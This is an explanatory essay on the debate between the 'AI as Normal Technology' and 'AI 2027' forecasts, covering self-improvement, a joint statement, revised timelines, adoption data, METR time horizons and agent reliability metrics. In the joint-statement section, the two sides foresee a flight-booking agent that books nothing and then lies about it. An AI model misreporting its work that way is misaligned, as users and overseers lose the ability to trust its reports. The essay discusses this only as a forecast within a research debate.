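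In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such figures mix risky uses with mundane ones like transcribing notes, and that only about 12% of doctors in a 2024 survey reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. That is a good answer to the statistics, but it doesn't address a better argument in the same part of Alexander's essay, that most adopters are irrelevant because his forecast requires only AI laboratories, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. If he is right, the number of hours an average office worker spends with a chatbot has little bearing on the forecast.

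The guide contains no reply to this, and the original essay explicitly excluded military AI from its analysis. But governments and armed forces are the sort of institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow, and the scenario itself shows procurement delaying the Pentagon, so the argument is convincing mainly for the laboratories.

Alexander called self-improvement the key disagreement and was struck by how little space the original essay gave it. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that there would be no single, discontinuous moment, but pointed out that a continuous exponential curve can still become very steep. He added that a laboratory with superintelligence could use it to remove other obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

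Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they think the limits outside an AI system would also keep self-improvement from leading to superintelligence. They also thought the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, and wrote that they had since noticed many more unsolved research problems.

Alexander expects a sufficiently capable AI to remove the external obstacles, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect those obstacles to prevent AI from becoming that capable. To settle this, one would need to know how far a laboratory can go before its research requires something only the outside world can provide, such as data from real customers or the results of slow physical experiments.

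Narayanan and Kapoor used self-driving cars to show that safety limits how fast AI can learn from the real world. Alexander replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. He concluded that the cars took decades because AI needs far more examples than a person does, and he saw no reason why that should remain true. The guide doesn't answer this either. Alexander seems right that learning could get much faster. But regulators license teenagers after a short test because they already know roughly how dangerous teenagers are. A new kind of driver has to prove its safety over a great many miles, however quickly it learned to drive.

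Alexander and the authors understood each other least about human limits. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, and that people are already near that limit. Alexander accepted that there is a limit but saw no reason to put it at the level of the best humans alive today. He argued that evolution did not select our ancestors for accurate forecasts, and that someone with more skill or better tools has surpassed each apparent human limit. He noted that an observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but researchers later identified amateurs who beat them.

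Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they reject the biological idea of human ability attributed to them. They count AI tools as part of human ability, so better AI improves both sides of the comparison. They argued that a well-trained team with relatively simple tools should get nearly all of the accuracy possible in forecasting, unlike in chess, where a machine wins by calculating far more than a person can.

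This clarifies the prediction but makes it harder to test than the original version, which compared AI with people who had only "simple automated tools". If human ability includes the use of AI, an AI could do almost all of a forecasting team's work and the result would still count as human performance.

Alexander's last main argument was that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if there were none. Narayanan and Kapoor had called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, and had contrasted it with nuclear war. Alexander answered that the line between the two is not so clear, since forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. He also recalled early March 2020, when some people dismissed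 the coronavirus because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. He added that even if the danger is fifty years off, preparing early may take little effort, as it would have with antibiotic resistance.

They did not answer this directly in the guide. But Alexander was partly arguing against a position he had inferred, since he acknowledged that they had not explicitly recommended ignoring speculative risks. Resilience is a way to prepare for dangers that nobody can estimate. The coronavirus is a good argument for taking simple precautions early. The real disagreement between the two sides is over whether a government should restrict a useful technology for years because of a danger that may not exist, and the coronavirus is less helpful for deciding that.

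### The joint statement

Alexander guessed that the two sides were about 75% allies. At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Carlini drafted a text, and the two sides edited it together. Asterisk magazine published it on 12 November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025).

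Both sides thought AI might match or beat human experts by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark that the leading companies were then reporting. They also thought AI might still fail at simple errands at the end of 2029, and would not be very surprised if an agent asked to book a flight to Paris sometimes got lost on the website, booked nothing, and then lied about it. They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like the present, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. The expectation about science was risky because one clear counterexample would refute it.

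The signatories all agree that AI is a normal technology until it reaches what they call "strong AGI". This is AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and so do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, firms hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust the systems. When AI automates one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research accelerates but not dramatically.

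This major concession means that several more years of slow adoption would not refute Kokotajlo and his colleagues, but also that they can't cite fast adoption of today's chatbots as proof that AI is abnormal. They qualified it in a footnote, saying that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if the final stage of progress toward it took a long time.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, "the normal technology view has failed and/or is no longer useful". They attached no probabilities to their original forecast, so this condition is about as close as they come to a deadline. Either side could lose by this test before the end of 2035.

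This condition is less demanding than it looks, however. By definition, strong AGI matches top humans at reliability and at adapting to new situations, so a system must overcome most of the technical obstacles in the original essay to qualify. It must also be in use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, which no one can build in a laboratory alone. A model that outperformed every scientist at OpenBrain but had no role in the wider economy might not meet their definition, though Kokotajlo and his colleagues would say the decisive event had already happened. Meeting the condition would therefore confirm that the framework had failed, but it probably wouldn't give much warning.

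They also said the framework might remain helpful if strong AGI arrives gradually, and they consider the end of that gradual process too distant to plan for. They expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs that people do better than the best AI. This is one of the few long-range numerical forecasts they have signed, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen clearly don't share it.

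Both camps signed up to a fairly long list of policies:

- Companies should disclose their safety measures, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers.
- Governments should hire people who can follow the technology.
- Nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decisions.
- Developers and users should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and should not rely on alignment as the only defence.
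- Governments should watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid self-improvement that a company hides from the public.

They all also supported the spread of useful AI products, since wider use brings benefits and teaches people about the risks. Their remaining dispute about safety is over what happens later. Narayanan and Kapoor think controls outside the model will help manage its effects, whereas *AI 2027* expects such controls to fail against an AI much more capable than the people running it. Alexander had earlier compared relying on these controls to relying on a secure web connection for protection against a national intelligence agency.

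The list makes the debate about timing less urgent for a legislator, who can pass an audit requirement without deciding who is right. It doesn't help with deciding whether to delay or ban a model, because the two forecasts still support different choices.

### How the *AI 2027* authors moved their dates

The year in the scenario's title was its authors' single most likely year for superhuman AI, but most of them never thought it was more likely than not to arrive by then. Lifland said in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published, even Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028. In November 2025 they added a note to the website to prevent misunderstanding.

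They have since revised their forecasts several times, first to later dates and then to earlier ones. They have also changed their milestones, so the rows below are not all directly comparable.

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031, Larsen 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians: Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035, Larsen 2033 |
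| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later than in their previous model |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median: mid 2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors of the update: likely in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

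The forecasts began to move later within weeks. In a May 2025 note in the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland lengthened his forecast somewhat after feedback on the model. A further correction in July made the median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. The biggest change came in December with the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it had fully automated coding. Since the scenario depends on that speedup, this was a concession that brought them a little closer to Narayanan and Kapoor.

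In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events. Progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which the forecasters later revised to about 75%, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At the 65% pace, the scenario's rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid 2029. But a writer at the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the most important measure was far below the average. The forecasters estimated that AI was accelerating its own development only 17% as much as they had predicted.

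Even so, their dates were already moving closer again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation forward by more than a year, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly and admitted to "huge weaknesses" in their main method, which extrapolates time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Nobody knows which finite time horizon, if any, would amount to full automation of coding. The forecasters added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies and the other on those companies' revenue.

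The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development, and they put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They based this mainly on a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the use of AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put AI's effect on the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario.

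The estimate is important but not very firm. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR also recalculated the increase under different assumptions about how hard the tests were, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. If the true figure is 1.1, AI has hardly changed the pace. For the public version, METR removed the detailed evidence for its view that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

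Much depends on how much AI speeds up research, which is hard to measure. Earlier in 2026 the forecasters thought the speedup was far smaller than they had predicted, and by November they thought it was greater. Some of that change probably reflects a real increase, but some may come from replacing their own estimate with METR's, which used internal data from a single company.

They had also loosened the milestone. In 2025, a superhuman AI researcher had to do the best human researcher's job 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers. In the 2026 update, the milestone is roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

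Other people also changed their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, though Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters attach years and probabilities to what they expect, so readers can measure how far their views have changed. Changes in Narayanan and Kapoor's views, such as their greater attention to self-improvement, are harder to measure. The AI Futures Project deserves credit for making its errors easier to catch, but that doesn't make its current forecast right. Within seven months of the scenario's publication, Kokotajlo had moved his median two years further into the future, and new evidence could lead him to move it again.

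The evidence for the November revision also concerns only the part of the scenario set inside OpenBrain. METR measured how quickly one company's models were improving. If its estimate holds up, self-improvement deserves more weight than Narayanan and Kapoor gave it in 2025. But the estimate doesn't show whether a government would waive its rules at an AI's request, or how soon a factory could follow the AI's instructions.

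## How fast AI is being adopted, and by which measure

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their reply to Thompson that their argument about jobs depends on how fast AI diffuses. Economists can measure that speed today, yet the two camps disagree about it as strongly as they do about superintelligence. Many people who expect rapid change believe the public is adopting AI faster than any earlier technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor "completely disagree", and they observe that each side seems to grow more certain as evidence comes in.

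The camps read the same data differently mainly because they look at different measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Recent figure for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Access | People who could use AI if they wanted to | Almost everyone with an internet connection |
| Users | People who use it at all | 62% of adults under 65 (May 2026) |
| Intensity of use | Share of working time that involves AI | 6.3% of work hours (spring 2026) |
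| Effect on output | Extra output per hour of work | Perhaps 1.6% to 2.2%, estimated from hours |

A company can change the access figure overnight by releasing a product, but the figures for hours and output change only as people rearrange their work. Adoption therefore looks very fast when measured by access and user numbers and slow when measured by hours and output, and both descriptions are accurate.

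The figures for users and hours come from the Real-Time Population Survey, in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming question about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. Narayanan and Kapoor took their best-known numbers from an early round of the survey.

### The essay's calculation, repeated with 2026 figures

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that 39.4% of adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only 10.6% of workers used it on the job every day. They estimated that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all work hours, based on how often and how long people used it.

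To estimate the effect on output, they assumed that AI makes an assisted hour 25% more productive, the median gain in five randomised studies. Multiplying 25% by the share of work hours assisted by AI, 0.5% to 3.5%, suggests that AI had raised American labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. This is a one-off rise in the level of productivity, not an addition to every year's growth.

"AI as Normal Technology" used these numbers to argue that adoption was slower than the headline 40% suggested, and Narayanan put them on a World Bank slide headed "Adoption happens at human speed". Bick and colleagues were more careful, warning that results from small experiments might not carry over to the whole economy.

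The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that workers used generative AI for 6.3% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026. Assuming the same 25% productivity gain during those hours, labour would be about 1.6% more productive overall, nearly twice the top of the original range.

The survey now also asks workers who used AI in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, so the 25% assumption is no longer necessary. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) puts the savings at 1.4% of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If people used all the saved time to produce more, productivity would be about 2.2% higher than without AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) more cautiously estimated a productivity gain of 1.1%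 when savings were about 1.4% of hours. The same ratio gives a gain of about 1.7% for the second quarter of 2026.

| | Work hours assisted | Help from AI | Rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, as in the essay | 0.5% to 3.5% | 25% per assisted hour (assumed) | 0.125% to 0.875% |
| Spring 2026, same method | 6.3% | 25% per assisted hour (assumed) | 1.6% |
| Spring 2026, from workers' reports | 6.3% | 2.2% of all work hours saved | 1.7% to 2.2% |

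Some of the increase comes from better measurement. In a later revision of their first paper, Bick and colleagues estimated that 1% to 7% of work hours in late 2024 were AI-assisted. That was double their earlier range, although the share of workers using AI had risen only slightly in the few months between the two estimates. Measured consistently, the share of work hours assisted by AI grew from 4.1% to 6.3%, or by about half, in under two years, according to the FRED Blog.

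Dividing time saved by hours assisted gives about 0.39 hours saved per assisted hour at the start of the FRED Blog's series and 0.35 at the end. The ratio did not rise even though models improved greatly over that period. The gains in time saved came from people using AI for more of their work, which is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

The survey evidence isn't conclusive. New users may be less skilled and pull the average down. The highest answer available is "more than 4" hours, so the survey can't show how large the biggest savings are. It also counts people's working hours, and an AI agent that works overnight takes up almost none of those, a problem that gets worse as agents improve.

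Seven quarterly figures are also too few to tell whether growth is linear or exponential. Time saved has risen by about half a percentage point a year since late 2024. If that continues, it will reach 10% of work hours around 2041. If it instead keeps growing by the same proportion, doubling about every two and a half years, it will get there in 2031. The 10% mark is arbitrary, but an effect that size would be hard to miss. Savings barely rose between the first and second quarters of 2026, but they had also stalled in mid-2025 before growing again.

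### What Narayanan and Kapoor object to

The guide gives several statistics that people cite as proof of rapid diffusion, including one about ChatGPT's reasoning, or "thinking", models. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered them, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor, keen users themselves, called the number "frankly pretty depressing".

People can have access to an AI model without using it. But use jumped when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so the obstacle was partly the menu for choosing one. OpenAI removed that obstacle with a software update, without waiting for hundreds of millions of people to change their habits. Some of what looks like slow human adaptation may be bad product design, which companies can fix quickly.

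Another example is a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than other services. Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparisons are unfair. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter are of little use until people's friends join, so they start slowly. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix launched with a limited catalogue and required a subscription. Pokémon Go and Threads grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster, and Threads was "something of a dud". Their main objection is that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work, so the chart has no bearing on the hard parts of diffusion.

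The guide adds that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later, which the chart leaves out. That criticism is fair, but the guide's own account also stops at a point that suits its argument. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, the month after the guide came out, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). So growth continued after the first curious users had tried it, although it is now much slower in percentage terms.

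They made a similar point in answering Alexander about doctors. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 12% in 2024, only one percentage point higher than a year earlier. These figures support their argument for 2024, but are too old to show much about what doctors do now.

The authors changed their minds about why many people feel that AI is arriving unusually fast. They had attributed the feeling to a cognitive bias that makes the change people are living through seem bigger than the ones they have already absorbed. "We now realize that we were wrong", they wrote in the guide. They now explain the feeling by comparing AI with dial-up internet. In the 1990s, high prices kept most people from buying a computer for years, and there were few websites to use anyway. Meanwhile, people tried the internet at work or at a friend's house, and the slow deployment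 gave them time to learn. With AI, each new capability is available as soon as people hear about it, so they constantly have to decide whether to use it.

The authors concede that the feeling has a real cause, but they still hold that people decide against using AI most of the time and that diffusion is at most slightly faster than before.

### The best evidence on the other side

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argued that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. The survey by Bick and colleagues supports this for overall use. Two years after the first mass-market product, 39.5% of adults used generative AI, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for personal computers after three. The Knight essay objects that a PC was expensive and that the comparison ignores hours of use.

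Generative AI owes its lead in adoption to use at home. At work, people took it up at about the same rate as the PC. That similarity supports "AI as Normal Technology", because the PC is one of the general-purpose technologies whose economic effects took decades. But the essay also suggested that AI adoption may have been "much slower" than PC adoption after accounting for intensity of use, and nobody has shown that with data on hours.

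*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the PC as a comparison and proposes social media, search and smartphones instead, which took years to take off, not decades. These are better precedents than the PC for how fast people start using something that is free or already on their phones, but worse ones for how fast firms reorganise. The essay also argues that a survey of adults leaves out AI that companies build into their own software and probably misses the heaviest users. This criticism seems right, and it matters more each year.

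Revenue captures some adoption that surveys miss. Epoch AI found that the major AI companies' combined annualised revenue grew more than tenfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* suggests that what firms spend on AI may be a more reliable sign of its value than what people say in surveys. The AI Futures Project now uses revenue in its forecasts. But revenue can grow tenfold from a small base, and a small group of heavy users can supply most of it. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst quoted by Willison (2026), pointed out that 90% or more of ChatGPT's users don't pay. Evans also noted that OpenAI talks about a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them, which is close to the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor draw.

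Surveys of workers give quite different totals depending on the question, but those repeated over time show use rising. In autumn 2025, nearly half of American workers used AI at least a few times a year, about a quarter used it a few times a week or more, and 12% used it daily, according to a Gallup survey reported by Fortune (2026). In 2023, only 21% had used it even occasionally. By February 2026, the share using it daily or several times a week had reached 28%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. The Federal Reserve's household survey of October 2025 found that one worker in four used generative AI on the job, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, while the Real-Time Population Survey found 41% a month later.

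Firms lag behind their employees in adopting AI. Allen (2026) reported in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, and that the share had grown by 68% in the year to September. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share between 17% and 20% over the following months. The long-run trend is hard to judge because the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 from the use of AI in producing goods or services to its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

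*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms use AI. The share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the unweighted share is 50% to 60%. But 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

Firms have also become good at predicting their own adoption. According to TechInformed's report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by then. The close match suggests that managers are planning adoption steadily rather than being repeatedly surprised by it.

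The gap between adoption by workers and adoption by firms supports both sides of the argument. Bick and colleagues concluded in 2024 that many people were using AI at firms that had not officially adopted it, which is what Scott Alexander had argued about doctors. But employers clearly matter too, since 83% of workers whose employer encouraged them to use generative AI did so, compared with 7% of those who reported no encouragement. That difference is very large, though some of it must come from the kind of firm that encourages AI.

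### Wide use, little depth

The most detailed evidence comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026). They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which they did and which of those they used AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI. But the share of workers who use AI for a task they do never exceeds 70%, and it exceeds 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks.

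Their framework is useful for the wider argument. AI's effect on productivity is a sum over all tasks:

*productivity gain = sum of (task's share of all work × share of workers who use AI for it × gain when they do)*

A worker starts using AI for a task when the gain outweighs everything that gets in the way, such as the effort of learning to use it or a rule against putting confidential records into a chatbot.

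Better models can therefore raise productivity in two ways. They help people who already use AI, which requires no further diffusion, and they make it worthwhile for others to start. Narayanan and Kapoor tend to overlook the first. It hasn't shown up in surveys so far, since savings per assisted hour have stayed flat, but in principle it could.

Workers also face obstacles to adopting AI. Equitable Growth's 2026 summary of the same research gives the example of medical secretaries. A common measure of what AI could do predicts that 61% of them would use it, but only 16.8% do. Likely reasons are privacy rules, the consequences of errors, and doubts about reliability. Computer and office-machine repairers, who have more freedom in how they work, use it far more than the same kind of measure predicts (75.7%). We would expect this pattern if limits outside the technology were holding back its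 use.

Whether AI is used depends even more on the worker than on the task. Differences between tasks explain only about 11% of the variation in which workers use AI for which tasks. Adding differences between individuals raises that to 44%, and age, education, race and sex account for very little of the increase. Experience with AI seems to explain some of the differences between individuals. When a worker's use of AI in their other tasks rises by 10 percentage points, the chance that they use it for a given task rises by an estimated 5 to 7 points. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users, although early adopters may simply be keener.

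Bick and colleagues expect people's use of AI to deepen as they gain experience. Adoption could then grow slowly, because people take time to learn, or it could speed up as each use makes the next one easier.

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, by job task. Chat logs record what people did with AI instead of what they remember doing. But Bick and colleagues explain that logs can't show how far adoption has spread, because the number of chats about a task depends on how common the task is, what share of workers use AI for it, and how many chats it takes each time. If Claude's logs contained twice as many chats about legal research as about budgeting, any of these could be the reason. The logs also leave out everyone who doesn't use AI.

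Chats are also hard to sort by task, because the sorting software usually has no information about the user's job. It put more than 15% of a sample of OpenAI's chats under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. When Bick and colleagues compared logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft with their own survey, the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4.

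### Output and jobs in late 2026

If AI is making labour about 2% more productive, the effect should be just about large enough to see in national statistics. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). That is faster than the 1.4% a year from 2015 to 2019, but it is at the low end of the range for the past two years, and productivity growth has not sped up as more people have started using AI.

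The survey suggests that AI adds as much as half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which could explain much of the improvement on the years before the pandemic. But growth sped up around the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared, so AI can't be the whole cause. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* described a St. Louis Fed analysis in which industries that reported saving more time with AI also had faster productivity growth. The economists who did the analysis warned that this was only a correlation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* calls the economy-wide evidence "early and mixed".

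Saving time may also not increase output, since someone who finishes a report an hour early may just go home. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* noted that some estimates assume workers put all the saved time to productive use.

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The count could be too high or too low, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and it misses companies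 that quietly stop hiring junior staff. Stanford HAI sees signs that the effect on jobs is falling mostly on the youngest workers in occupations exposed to AI.

Data centres also add to employment and GDP while they are still being built, whether or not anyone uses the AI. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, but those jobs don't prove that AI is diffusing rapidly.

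Narayanan and Kapoor expected roughly these numbers: wide use, a small effect on output and no jump in unemployment. But their opponents predicted nothing very different for 2026. The fast change in *AI 2027* begins inside a laboratory, and its main authors agreed in the joint statement that even early 2029 would look basically like the present. Low unemployment is a particularly poor test of who was right, since unemployment can stay low during rapid adoption if firms use AI to produce more with the staff they have. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* (2026), firms in the bank's region reported doing that, although most were still experimenting.

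A fast change that had already started in a few occupations would also be slow to show up in economy-wide averages. Workers in computer and mathematical jobs saved up to 3.8% of their hours in 2025 (FRED, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*), about twice the national figure. About 94% of American work hours still involve no generative AI, so even a large improvement in the other 6% would barely change the total.

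## Reasoning models and agents: whether reliability kept up with capability

People may use AI for so little of their work partly because it fails too often. In April 2025, "AI as Normal Technology" listed this capability-reliability gap among the limits on how fast AI is adopted, so the argument wasn't a later attempt to explain away better models. Models can now do far longer and harder tasks. If they have also become reliable, one of the essay's obstacles to adoption is gone.

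### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The best-known measure of the gains is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a newer and harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Before 2024 it grew about threefold a year, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a clear speed-up on several measures, starting around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024.

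*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how researchers calculate a horizon. They time human experts on many tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer, and find the task length at which that chance is 50%. A stricter threshold gives a much shorter horizon. METR's figures for GPT-5, relayed on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Even 80% would be too low for most work that nobody will check.

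According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's time horizon measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", so its flaws matter to both sides. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, which was all above 30 minutes.

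The trend is also more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. METR also had to change its tasks along the way, because the original ones mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

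None of this casts much doubt on the growth itself, but it is less clear how far the growth extends beyond tasks that a computer can mark. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results and works best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the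 bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

Time horizons measured on tasks from real workplaces are much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR-based estimates with data OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, he found, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

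Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, but these are less convincing because they are based on an assumed horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models in September. METR's highest measurement two months later was 27 hours at only 50% success. Employees may also ask for things that are impossible or badly specified, which would shorten the internal horizons. Still, a thirtyfold gap is too large to ignore, and Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of benchmarks would lead one to expect it.

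### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Narayanan and Kapoor set out to measure the gap with four colleagues at Princeton in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026). The paper takes its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Besides the average success rate, engineers in these fields check whether a system behaves the same way each time, copes with disturbances, fails in ways people can anticipate, and limits the damage when it fails. The paper measures these four dimensions with twelve metrics.

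| Dimension | What the metrics capture | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when a tool breaks, a data format changes or a user rephrases the request | Most models already do well with faults and formats; modest gains on rephrasing |
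| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and is higher when it is right than when it is wrong | Confidence matches success much better; separating right from wrong has improved on only one of two benchmarks |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results | Far fewer violations |

The paper's first version appeared in February 2026. The later conference version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid 2026, and corrects an error that readers had found in the consistency calculation. The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent talks to customers and issues refunds or changes bookings. The researchers used only 26 of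 its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then rephrased the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail 20% of the time. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and they used another language model to check whether the agent had broken any rules.

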